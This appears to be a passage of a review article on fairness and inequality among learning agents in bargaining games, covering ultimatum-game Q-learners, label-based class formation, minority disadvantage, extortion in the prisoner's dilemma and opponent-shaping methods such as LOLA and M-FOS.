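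Whether agents settle on an even split depends crucially on what they remember. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, kept $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 0.9 but limited the proposer's memory to its own last offer. When both agents maximised only their payoffs, they no longer split evenly and instead settled on an offer of 0.3. This makes sense because the proposer's state is now the same whether the responder accepted 0.3 or refused it. The proposer can't learn to raise its offer specifically after a refusal, so refusing is much less useful to the responder. Since the rewards and learning rule were unchanged, this is strong evidence that they aren't sufficient to produce an even split.

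Another limitation, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agents had only a few offers to choose from. Responders gain so little by moving from 0.45 to 0.5 that agents with more closely spaced options might often settle slightly below half. *Q-learning promotes the evolution of fairness and generosity in the ultimatum game*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, comes closer to continuous offers. As Zheng and colleagues describe in their review, agents on a two-dimensional grid learn whether to raise, lower or keep their offers and thresholds. Two settings control the size of these adjustments, and fairness increases when the settings are unequal. These agents were fairer than agents that imitate their neighbours, and again did best with a small $\alpha$ and a large $\gamma$.

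Zheng and colleagues also tested a population of 50 agents in a line, each playing its two nearest neighbours, and again found more than 80 per cent fair choices. This adds less than it might seem to, because each agent keeps separate Q-tables for each neighbour, which makes the population much like a collection of independent pairs.

The comparison with people is loose as well. Zheng and colleagues say that offers below 20 per cent would fail about 80 per cent of the time, much as they do in experiments. But this figure reflects the share of responders with a threshold of 0.5, and proposers hardly ever make them a low offer once the agents have settled. The agents also need tens of thousands of rounds just to stop making failed deals, while the people in Roth and Erev's experiments played only ten. According to the review itself, direct tests on people are lacking and other learning models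 might fit the same data.

### Rewarding equality directly

A designer can also make fairness part of what the agents want. In their main model, Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one Q-table for its own payoff and another for equality. The equality table receives a reward $r$ whenever both agents earn the same amount. To choose an action, the agent combines the tables:

$$\hat{Q} = (1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{payoff}} + \omega\,Q_{\text{equality}}.$$

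With $\omega = 0$, both agents remember the full previous round and about 85 per cent of offers are fair, as in the original model. Raising $\omega$ or $r$ increases this share to nearly 100 per cent.

The responders behave less predictably. With $r = 0.2$ and a weak concern for equality ($\omega = 0.2$), most keep a threshold of 0.5. At $\omega = 0.5$, proposers always offer half apart from random exploration, but most responders would accept 0.3. At $\omega = 0.8$, most responders again demand half.

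Zhang and colleagues call the responders at $\omega = 0.5$ "forgiving" because they accept the occasional low offer that a fair proposer makes by accident. A rough calculation for a single round may explain why they accept. Accepting 0.3 gives a responder a weighted value of $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Refusing leaves both agents with nothing, which counts as equal and is worth $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. At $\omega = 0.8$, accepting is worth 0.06 and refusing 0.16. At $\omega = 0.2$, accepting would also be worth more in the short run, but the responder still needs a high threshold because the proposer would take advantage of a low one.

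With the equality reward at $\omega = 1$, responders no longer care whether they get 0.5 or nothing, as long as the proposer gets the same. They choose all three thresholds about equally often, including 0.8, at which they reject every offer of half.

Zhang and colleagues also gave only the responder a concern for equality and paired it with the proposer that sees only its own last offer. As this concern grew, the outcome for everyone moved from 0.3 to an equal split. A selfish proposer with little memory will therefore learn to offer half if the responder wants equality strongly enough.

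An earlier model used a different form of inequity aversion. de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, took a formula called Homo Egualis from behavioural economics. For $n$ agents with payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, agent $i$ has utility

$$u_i = x_i - \frac{a}{n-1}\sum_{x_j > x_i}(x_j - x_i) - \frac{b}{n-1}\sum_{x_i > x_j}(x_i - x_j).$$

The parameter $a$ measures how much an agent minds having less than others, and $b$ how much it minds having more. In a two-player ultimatum game, the responder refuses any offer that would give it negative utility, so it accepts only offers of at least $a/(1+2a)$ of the total. This threshold is about 27 per cent when $a = 0.6$ and is never more than half for any $a$.

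Unlike the Q-learners, these agents can choose any share. Each keeps a bell curve of possible demands. In every round it tries both the centre of the curve and a random draw from it, then shifts the centre towards whichever did better. The table shows the average results for $a = 0.6$ and a total of 100.

| How much agents mind having more ($b$) | Can the responder refuse? | Proposer | Responder |
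|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.3 | No | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72.3 | 27.7 |

A proposer voluntarily shares equally only if $b$ is above 0.5. Otherwise, it learns to offer just enough to avoid a refusal. A responder's dislike of inequality therefore leads to less than an equal split here, unless it is extremely strong. Zhang and colleagues found equal splits even when only the responder cared about inequality, partly because their proposers could not offer anything between 0.3 and 0.5.

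In the Nash demand game, de Jong and colleagues' agents averaged 48.2 each. These runs started from an equal split, so they mainly show that the agents could stay there, though the researchers say that starting from other valid splits made no significant difference. The original learning rule could not keep agents at an equal split, because payoffs suddenly drop to zero when the demands exceed the total. De Jong and colleagues therefore limited how far one bad round could shift an agent's demand, and made agents lower their demands after getting nothing.

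With more players, the split can depend heavily on the order of moves. In a three-player version of the ultimatum game, two agents take what they want in turn, and the third accepts the rest or refuses. The first two learned to take 41 each, leaving 18 for the third. The third agent would accept as little as 15.8 per cent, because the formula averages its disadvantage over the other agents.

### One proposer and several responders

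Groups can also vote on an offer. In *Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016), a proposer makes one offer to $N-1$ responders, who share it equally if at least $M$ of them accept. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. The agents come from a population of 50 and use Roth-Erev learning.

If one acceptance is enough to pass a deal, proposers offer less to larger groups, because at least one responder is likely to have a low threshold. If every responder must accept, proposers offer more to larger groups, because one strict responder can block the deal. The voting rule can therefore make proposers more generous even though no agent has a preference for fairness.

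These offers may still be unfair to individual responders. Santos and colleagues treat half as the fair amount in the two-player game, but a proposer that offers half to four responders keeps 50 per cent, while each responder gets 12.5 per cent. An equal split among the five would require an offer of 80 per cent.

The responders' thresholds also rise towards one half as groups grow, but this may not mean they have learned to be strict, because thresholds chosen at random would also average one half. Each responder receives only a small part of the offer, so it has only a weak incentive to learn to accept less. Roth and Erev's responders were slow to accept low offers for the same reason.

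### Neural networks that negotiate

Before these Q-learning studies, researchers had used neural networks to bargain over more complicated goods. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divide a random collection of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has its own private values for the items. They take turns proposing a division, and either can accept the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing.

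At first, Cao and colleagues always allowed ten turns. This turned the negotiation into an ultimatum game: the agent that moved first learned to wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer, and the other agent had to accept it or get nothing. To prevent this, the researchers drew the number of turns at random between 4 and 10, so that neither agent knew which turn would be its last.

Selfish agents then learned to divide the items fairly evenly. Each received more than half of the value it placed on the whole collection, because they could trade items they cared less about. Unlike Zheng's Q-learners, these agents didn't remember previous games, so they couldn't punish a partner for an earlier bad offer. Their bargaining power came from the ability to make counter-offers within the same game. This fits Garrido-Merchán's calculation, in which counter-offers and patience bring the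 predicted split close to half.

The agents also needed binding proposals. When Cao and colleagues let selfish agents exchange only arbitrary symbols, the agents didn't learn to negotiate. One agent took everything, and which one did kept changing. Their combined payoff was about 75 per cent of the maximum, no better than without communication. Agents rewarded with the sum of both payoffs did learn to use the symbols, and reached 99 per cent. But this reward favours giving each item to whichever agent values it most, even if one agent ends up with nearly everything.

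Differences between the agents can also make the split uneven. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues had two agents claim squares on a grid by walking over them. If one stepped on a square the other had claimed, the game ended and both lost a point. Some agents judged each move by its average result, and others by the average of its worst results. Although both agents had equal opportunities to claim squares, the more cautious an agent was, the smaller its share tended to be, as bargaining theory predicts.

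In a second game, Schmid and colleagues had a seller and a buyer negotiate the price of a product whose quality only the seller knew. Both would have gained from a sale at either quality, but they made fewer deals when high and low quality were about equally likely. The buyer was reluctant to pay for quality it couldn't see, and the seller wouldn't sell a good product for the price of a bad one.

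Neural networks can also make continuous offers instead of choosing from a fixed list. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one actor-critic network to make offers and another to decide when to accept. The agents could negotiate over one resource or several at once, and they played against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies.

Some of these opponents conceded on a timetable, whatever the other side did, and the networks learned to exploit them. Others responded to the networks' behaviour, for instance by matching their concessions. Against these opponents, the networks reached fairer results, in some cases by making threats that would not have been worth carrying out.

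Training can also make agents more or less generous. In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) trained agents with varying degrees of selfishness to negotiate the clauses of a contract, and the agents behaved consistently with their training. In negotiations with people, the trained agents often did better than their human opponents.

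## When does a population split into a favoured and a disadvantaged group?

In most of the models so far, agents can't see what kind of partner they are facing. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) showed that when agents can see a label on their partners, even a meaningless one such as a colour, they sometimes settle on a convention that gives one group more than twice as much as the other.

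### Bargaining from memory

The model builds on Young's, in which agents respond to a sample of past demands. Agents play the Nash demand game and can ask for 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. Each agent remembers what its last $m$ opponents demanded and expects the next opponent to behave like them. It chooses the demand with the highest expected payoff, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks a demand at random.

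Suppose an agent remembers ten opponents, of whom five demanded 70, two demanded 50 and three demanded 30.

| Possible demand | Remembered opponents it would fit with | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 of 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 5 of 10 | 25 |
| 70 | 3 of 10 | 21 |

The agent therefore demands 30. If two demands for 50 replaced two of the demands for 70 in its memory, asking for 50 would succeed seven times in ten and earn an average of 35, so the agent would switch to 50.

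Without labels, either nearly everyone ends up demanding 50, or the agents enter what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which they demand 30 or 70 but hardly ever 50. An agent that has never met a demand for 50 has no reason to make one, because 70 succeeds against the same opponents, those who demand 30, and yields more.

In one run with 100 agents, the fractious state lasted more than a billion periods, with each agent playing about once per period. The agents received about a quarter of the pie on average, half of what an equal split would have given them. But no lasting classes formed, because individual agents kept switching between high and low demands.

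### What a label changes

Axtell and colleagues then made half the agents dark and half light. Agents of both colours followed the same rules, but kept separate memories of dark and light opponents. With 50 agents of each colour, a memory of 20 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, different random starts led to four different outcomes:

- Agents split the pie about equally both within and between the groups.
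- The groups split equally with each other, but light agents remained fractious among themselves.
- Each group split equally within itself, but dark agents demanded 70 from light agents, who demanded 30.
- Dark agents took 70 from light agents and split equally among themselves, while light agents were fractious among themselves.

The unequal conventions formed within 260 periods and can persist without prejudice. Light agents ask for 30 because dark agents usually ask for 70 when the two meet, and dark agents ask for 70 because light agents usually accept 30.

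Labels make such a convention possible because agents can base their demands on them. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) considers blue agents who bargain only with green ones and demand either 4 or 6 out of 10. Suppose 60 per cent of blue agents and 30 per cent of green agents demand 6. A blue agent that demands 6 succeeds 70 per cent of the time and earns 4.2 on average, more than the 4 it would get by demanding 4. A green agent that demands 6 earns only 2.4 on average. High demands therefore spread among blue agents and die out among green ones.

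The thumb rule in Herrmann and Skyrms's model prevents failed bargains in the same way. But under that rule an agent with a thumb of average length wins some meetings and loses others, whereas a rule based on colour puts a whole group on the losing side.

### How long an unfair convention lasts

Equal splits within and between the groups are stochastically stable if memories are long enough and the population is much larger than the memory length. As in Young's model, the side with the larger share lowers its demand more easily. With a memory of ten, a dark agent used to getting 70 lowers its demand once three of its last ten light opponents have demanded 50, while an agent used to an equal split has no reason to lower its demand until four have demanded 70.

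However, one dark agent demanding 50 instead of 70 has little effect. Each light agent it meets adds one demand for 50 to a memory full of demands for 70. The light agent needs six demands for 50 in its memory before demanding 50 earns it as much as demanding 30. The convention therefore changes only when many such mistakes happen close together. Longer memories raise the number of mistakes required, and less noise makes mistakes rarer.

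Axtell and colleagues measured how long an unlabelled population of 10 agents took to move from the fractious state to the equal split. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the move took more than 100,000 periods on average at a memory length of 13, and about a million at 18. The waiting time grew exponentially with both memory length and the number of agents.

Conventions between labelled groups last even longer than the fractious state without labels. With 10 agents of each colour, a memory of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, escapes from the class system were too rare to study systematically, whereas the fractious state took only thousands of periods to break down under comparable conditions. Equality's long-run advantage therefore does little to help a disadvantaged group.

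### Other learning rules and fixed neighbours

*New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* (Poza and colleagues, 2011) replicated the model and tested small changes to its decision rule. *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices* (Poza, Santos and colleagues, 2011) placed 100 agents on a grid, where they bargained only with their eight neighbours. All the long-lasting patterns of the original model also appeared on the grid. Different parts of the same group could also settle on different patterns, because agents on the borders between them kept changing their demands and stopped either pattern from spreading.

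These agents responded only to the most common demand they remembered. An agent that remembered four demands for 30, three for 50 and three for 70 would ask for 70, although asking for 50 would earn more on average. Discriminatory conventions appeared more often under this simpler rule.

A model with reinforcement learners casts more doubt on the original result. In *Persistence of discrimination*, Weisbuch (2017) replaced memories of opponents' demands with a strength $J_j$ for each of the agent's own demands. After every game, all strengths shrink by a fraction $\gamma$, and the agent adds its payoff to the strength of the demand it made. It chooses demand $j$ with probability

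$$P_j = \frac{e^{\beta J_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta J_k}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that the agent follows its strongest preference more consistently.

With two groups of 100 agents, one group came to take 70 from the other only if the starting strengths already favoured this outcome. Weisbuch concludes that learning can strengthen and preserve discrimination, but that it doesn't emerge from an unbiased start. This seems too general, because O'Connor's *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017) used agents like those of Axtell and colleagues, which started with no memories and made random first demands, and some populations still settled on unequal conventions. Whether discrimination can emerge by chance therefore depends on how agents learn, and perhaps on group size, since chance differences tend to average out in large groups.

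Lasting inequality doesn't always require labels. In *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity*, Weisbuch (2018) put the same kind of learners on a grid, where fair and unfair regions could exist side by side. When each agent had four neighbours, the unfair regions often formed chessboard patterns, with agents who demanded 70 surrounded by agents who demanded 30. Neighbours never changed, so an agent's position worked much like a label.

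These patterns were very stable. At $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$, an agent that had settled on demanding 30 tried something else roughly twice in a thousand games, while one that regularly got 70 deviated less than once in a million. When disadvantaged agents tried asking for 50, they got nothing as long as their neighbours still demanded 70.

### Why a smaller group can lose out

When the groups are equally large, chance determines which one is favoured. Bruner found that a smaller group is more likely to end up disadvantaged, even if its members have the same abilities and preferences as everyone else. Minority members meet majority members much more often than majority members meet minority members, so the minority adapts to the other group faster.

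Suppose a minority makes up 20 per cent of a population that divides 10 units, with possible demands of 4, 5 and 6. If all three are equally common at first, demanding 4 earns 4 on average, demanding 5 earns 3.3 and demanding 6 earns 2, so both groups have a reason to lower their demands. But a minority agent plays 80 per cent of its games against the other group, while a majority agent plays only 20 per cent. After one generation of the replicator dynamics, the groups make the following demands of each other.

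| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 4 | 41% | 35% |
| Demand 5 | 35% | 34% |
| Demand 6 | 24% | 31% |

A majority agent who demands 6 from the minority now earns about 2.5 on average, while a minority agent who demands 6 from the majority earns only 2.1. The minority has started to demand less before the majority has changed much, which makes high demands more attractive to the majority.

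In Bruner's simulations, groups of equal size reached an equal split nearly 60 per cent of the time, and each group came out ahead in about half of the remaining runs. When one group made up 1 per cent of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62 per cent of runs and the larger share in less than 7 per cent. Bruner calls this disadvantage to the minority the cultural Red King effect, after a theory in biology that the slower-evolving of two species can gain an advantage.

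Naidu and colleagues found that the smaller side has an advantage when groups overturn an established convention, whereas Bruner's result is about which convention forms initially.

Learning quickly is a disadvantage only if agents first learn to ask for less. Suppose the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, and partners are equally likely to make each one. Asking for 2 then earns 2 on average, asking for 5 earns 3.3 and asking for 8 earns 2.7, so a fast learner moves away from the low demand. O'Connor found that the majority was more likely to lose out with these demands, although an equal split was the most common result.

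O'Connor argues that several common conditions make minority disadvantage more likely:

- Agents who are averse to risk prefer the low demand because it always succeeds.
- Suspicion of strangers can lead both groups to open with high demands, which the minority then adapts to first. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90 per cent, increasing this suspicion raised the majority's chance of getting the larger share from 20 to about 85 per cent.
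- If some agents already expect the majority to get more, the minority quickly adapts to that expectation.

The effect also depends on how agents update their behaviour. Bruner found no effect when the same fraction of each group switched to its best response at every step, because the two groups then adapted equally fast. O'Connor's agents also chose best responses, but they learned from their own meetings, so minority agents gained experience of the other group faster. *The Cultural Red Queen and the Cultural Red King*, a chapter in her 2019 book *The Origins of Unfairness*, extends the argument to other groups that react to each other at different speeds.

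*Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2022) uses a more recent model and finds that majorities also have an advantage in Hawk-Dove when conflict is damaging and neither group starts out ahead.

### Tests with people

People can develop conventions around meaningless labels too. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) randomly labelled players red or blue and had them play Hawk-Dove. A convention developed that favoured one colour. When the researchers later added an option to cooperate, players of the disadvantaged colour mostly cooperated with one another, while players of the favoured colour did not.

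Whether a population splits also depends on who meets whom. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011), people playing Hawk-Dove in a single population stayed close to a mixture of strategies that favoured no one. When the same players were matched across two separate populations, their behaviour moved towards an equilibrium in which one population did much better than the other.

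*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) tested Bruner's explanation with 112 people in 14 sessions. Each session had a group of six and a group of two, and people played only against the other group. Both members of the smaller group played in all 100 rounds, while members of the larger group played in about 33 each. Players could choose 4 or 6 out of 10, and they didn't know there were groups.

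In the first 20 rounds, the two groups chose 4 about equally often. In the last 20, members of the smaller group chose it 69 per cent of the time and members of the larger group 50 per cent. This supports the idea that differences in experience can put a minority at a disadvantage. But the evidence is weak, because an experiment with so few sessions would have only a 58 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size. Mohseni and colleagues also left out the option of demanding 5, so the experiment can't show whether people would have avoided inequality by splitting equally.

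### Classes among reinforcement learners

*The emergence of social inequality* (Oliveira, 2023) studied 120 Q-learners that estimated the average payoff of each demand. They bargained with their neighbours over resources, and the amount available depended on both agents' wealth. In one version, the agents sat in a ring with two neighbours each and started with equal wealth. They learned to use about 98 per cent of the resources, but most ended with between 0.4 and 1.5 times their initial wealth.

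The learners in Oliveira's simulation rarely reach equality, and Oliveira concludes that a society based on absolute equality isn't sustainable. That doesn't follow, because if everyone in the ring demanded half, no agent could gain by asking for something else. The simulation also produces rich and poor individuals, with no visible groups.

In another version, Oliveira arranged the agents in a hexagon with up to 12 classes and gave the higher classes more wealth. These classes were part of the design, so the simulation can show only whether they last. With four classes, all the classes eventually had about the same average wealth. With six or twelve, agents who started richer tended to stay richer.

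Moving agents to positions that matched their current wealth made the hierarchy more stable. In the twelve-class society, 77 per cent of agents who started in the poorest class also finished there. This is fairly unsurprising, because the rule put wealthy agents next to each other, where they could bargain over larger pies.

Reputation can also create differences between groups. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) uses a game in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit. An observer then gives the donor a good or bad reputation. The groups can receive very different amounts of help, even though the agents don't divide a fixed resource.

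Each agent in Smit and Santos's model sees its partner's reputation and whether they belong to the same group. In their mathematical analysis, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority always refuses to help. But under some rules that judge members of the two groups differently, the majority can keep helping only its own members while the minority helps nobody. If one whole group ignores group membership, discrimination by the other group isn't stable.

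In simulations with 45 majority and 5 minority Q-learners, a rule called stern judging led to cooperation and fairness close to what the analysis predicted. Under this rule, agents earn a good reputation by helping those with good reputations and refusing to help those with bad ones. Several other rules that could in theory support fair cooperation worked less well, because the agents often failed to learn the necessary strategies. When helping brought smaller benefits, even stern judging worked reliably only if enough agents began with a cooperative strategy.

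Even when judgements are unbiased, agents may not treat both groups alike while they are learning. In an earlier workshop paper, *Learning Fair Cooperation in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity* (2023), Smit and Santos found that agents could learn to cooperate faster with the majority group, even under a rule that ignored group labels.

### Are the groups built into the result?

The main objection to these models is that the modeller supplies the groups. Labels are permanent, agents usually read them perfectly, and the modeller decides who meets whom. These assumptions affect the results. Bruner found that, with a minority of 25 per cent, the added disadvantage disappeared if agents misread more than about 5 per cent of labels, and an equal split became by far the most likely outcome.

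The modeller gives the agents a visible difference but doesn't decide which group, if any, it will favour. In the model of Axtell and colleagues, the rules favour neither dark nor light agents, and an agent's label doesn't help predict its behaviour until chance has led the groups to behave differently. The experiment with red and blue players shows that people also pick up on such differences. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that group cues alone can influence language models.

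In one condition of *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024), a deep reinforcement learning agent learned to predict with 95 per cent accuracy what familiar agents would do, but could do no better than 50 per cent with unfamiliar agents, because their visible identities were unrelated to their skills.

Bruner found that a minority is just as likely to end up with the smaller share when both groups seek out their own members as when meetings are random. Suppose the minority makes up 20 per cent of the population. With random meetings, it plays 80 per cent of its games against the majority, and the majority plays 20 per cent of its games against the minority. If both groups seek out their own members, these figures might fall to 64 and 16 per cent, but the minority still meets the other group four times as often as the majority does.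 Minority members do lose less overall, because they take part in fewer unequal bargains.

The reply successfully defends Bruner's claim that a minority can become disadvantaged without prejudice or differences in ability. It doesn't show how often this happens in real societies, where groups also differ in wealth, power and history. The designers of software agents do choose what the agents can see. Agents that can't distinguish between groups can't demand 70 from one and 50 from the other, although having fixed neighbours can still keep some agents at a disadvantage, as in Weisbuch's grid.

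## When do learning agents reward each other's restraint, and when does one exploit the other?

In most of the games so far, the agents had something of a fixed size to divide. In other situations there is little to divide unless both agents hold back, and one of them may hold back more than the other. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2. Each agent earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If the first agent cooperates in a fraction $x$ of rounds and the second in a fraction $y$, their average payoffs are

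$$u_1 = 2y - x, \qquad u_2 = 2x - y.$$

If both agents always cooperate, each earns 1. If the first cooperates in only 80 per cent of rounds while the second always cooperates, the first earns 1.2 and the second 0.6.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

An independent learner, often called a naive learner, treats its partner as part of a fixed environment. If $y$ were fixed, cooperating more would only lower the agent's payoff, $2y - x$, so the agent learns to defect. Its partner learns the same thing, and both end up with a payoff of zero.

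Memory of past moves can change this, because the partner's behaviour can then depend on the agent's. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $p$ after the agent has cooperated and $q$ after it has defected. In the long run $y = q + (p-q)x$, so the agent earns

$$2q + \big(2(p-q) - 1\big)\,x.$$

Cooperating now earns more than defecting if $p - q$ is greater than 1/2. Tit-for-tat meets this condition, since $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. But if $p$ and $q$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, as they might be before training, the difference exceeds 1/2 only one time in eight. An agent therefore learns to defect against most untrained partners, even though both could remember and reciprocate.

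In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners that could remember the previous round. The learners played the same game with 2 subtracted from every payoff, which doesn't affect the incentives. With the 2 added back, they ended up earning 0.02 per round, almost exactly the payoff for constant defection.

This outcome is common but not inevitable. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 result by Quentin Bertrand and colleagues, in which Q-learners that train against themselves and start with optimistic estimates learn a cooperative strategy called Pavlov. Pavlov repeats a move that went well and switches after one that went badly.

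### Extortion

An agent can also use memory to reward its partner's cooperation only partially. William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012) showed that some strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed, unequal relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does.

Here is one such strategy. After the partner cooperates, the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.8. After the partner defects, it always defects. In the long run $x = 0.8y$, so the payoffs are

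$$u_1 = 2y - 0.8y = 1.2y, \qquad u_2 = 1.6y - y = 0.6y.$$

The extortioner earns twice as much as its partner at every value of $y$. The partner can reduce both payoffs by defecting, but it can't change the ratio. Its best reply is to always cooperate, which earns it 0.6 and the extortioner 1.2.

An extortioner can take more by returning less of its partner's cooperation. The table assumes that the partner always cooperates.

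| Cooperation returned | Extortioner earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (tit-for-tat) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Extortion looks a lot like the ultimatum game, with the rate of return as the offer, a comparison Press and Dyson also make. A partner that only adapts will give in, but one that understands the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms.

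People often gave in to extortion in experiments. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) paired people with computer players. In long games where people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and over half of the extortionate programs eventually scored more than they would have through mutual cooperation. Refusing to give in probably seems pointless to people who know their opponent is a program, since a fixed program won't change its strategy.

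Extortioners do badly against each other. If both agents return only 80 per cent, then $x = 0.8y$ and $y = 0.8x$, which is possible only if both are zero and neither agent cooperates. Extortioners could avoid this if they recognised each other, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that opponents would soon evolve to get around this recognition. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) studies "unbending" strategies, which refuse extortion and can push an extortioner that learns towards fairness.

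### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

Press and Dyson worked out the mathematics of extortion. In opponent shaping, agents account for how their behaviour affects what their partner learns, which lets them discover extortionate strategies or fairer ones. LOLA, by Foerster and colleagues, was the first such method.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters that determine the two agents' behaviour, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected long-run rewards. A naive agent 1 changes $\theta_1$ in whatever direction increases $V^1$ fastest, with $\theta_2$ held fixed. A LOLA agent instead assumes that its partner is about to take a naive learning step of its own,

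$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2,$$

and tries to maximise its reward after that step. This adds a term to the update:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V^1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2.$$

Here $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. $\nabla_{\theta_2}V^1$ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's behaviour. $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2$ measures how agent 1 can change the direction in which agent 2 learns.

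Suppose agent 1 returns a fraction $r = 0.6$ of its partner's cooperation, and the partner cooperates with probability $y = 0.5$. As in the extortion example, $V^1 = (2-r)y$ and $V^2 = (2r-1)y$. The naive gradient for $r$ is $-y = -0.5$, so a naive agent would return less. But $V^1$ rises with the partner's cooperation at a rate of $2 - r = 1.4$, and raising $r$ strengthens the partner's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 2. LOLA's extra term is therefore $2.8\eta$. If $\eta$ is above about 0.18, this term outweighs the naive gradient and the LOLA agent returns more cooperation.

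LOLA considers only one learning step, and the agent must know its partner's parameters or estimate them from its moves. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed both restrictions with a method called M-FOS. It treats the whole learning process as an outer game:

- One step of the outer game is a complete episode of the ordinary, inner game.
- The state consists of both agents' current policies or, in a more complex game, a record of their recent play.
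- The shaper's action is to choose its policy for the next episode.
- Its reward is what it earns in that episode, after which the partner learns and the next step begins.

The shaper maximises its total reward over 100 such steps in the matrix games, so it can learn to give up reward early if that makes its partner easier to exploit later. Lu and colleagues paired different learners in the prisoner's dilemma, with these results after adding 2 to each payoff.

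| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS and naive | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, it takes somewhat more than half of the gains, but the naive learner still does much better than it would with another naive learner. M-FOS leaves its partner worse off than constant defection would. It plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates, then alternates between something like extortion and outright defection.

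The naive learner could guarantee itself at least 0 by always defecting, so this exploitation isn't a stable convention. M-FOS can keep exploiting the learner because the learner changes its policy in small steps and never catches up. When Lu and colleagues let the partner see M-FOS's next policy and play nearly the best response to it, M-FOS earned 1.29 with a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion.

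### Rewarding the partner at the right moment

Duque and colleagues reduced opponent shaping to a change in one quantity, the advantage. An agent's advantage $A_t$ is how much better things turn out for it at time $t$ than it would have expected before the actions taken then. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage with

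$$A_t^{*} = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1\right)A_t^2.$$

The sum in brackets is positive if the interaction has recently gone well for agent 1. The term $A_t^2$ is positive if the current actions are good for the partner. Their product is positive when agent 1 helps its partner after doing well or hurts it after doing badly. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives older events less weight, and $\beta$ sets how strong the effect is.

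For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, and suppose that cooperating has an advantage of $-0.5$ for agent 1 and $+1$ for its partner. If agent 1's advantage in the previous round was $+2$, the sum is 1.8 and the modified advantage is $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.12$, so cooperation becomes more likely. If it was $-2$, the modified advantage is $-2.12$, and cooperation becomes less likely.

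The formula assumes that the partner chooses actions more often when it expects a higher reward from them. Helping the partner now raises the value of the partner's earlier actions that led to this point, so agent 1 has a reason to reinforce those actions if they were good for agent 1. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's extra term can be written in a similar form. In the prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

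They also tested the method in a repeated bargaining game. In each round, two agents say how much of an item they want, from 0 to 5. If agent $a$ values the item at $v_a$ and asks for $p_a$, while the other agent asks for $p_o$, agent $a$ earns

$$r_a = \frac{p_a\,v_a}{\max(5,\;p_a+p_o)}.$$

Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other, and both agents know these values. If there are two items and each agent values a different one more, a greedy agent asks for 5 of each. A restrained agent asks for 5 of the item it values more and only 1 of the other.

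| | Other agent restrained | Other agent greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained agent earns | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| Greedy agent earns | 4.67 | 3.00 |
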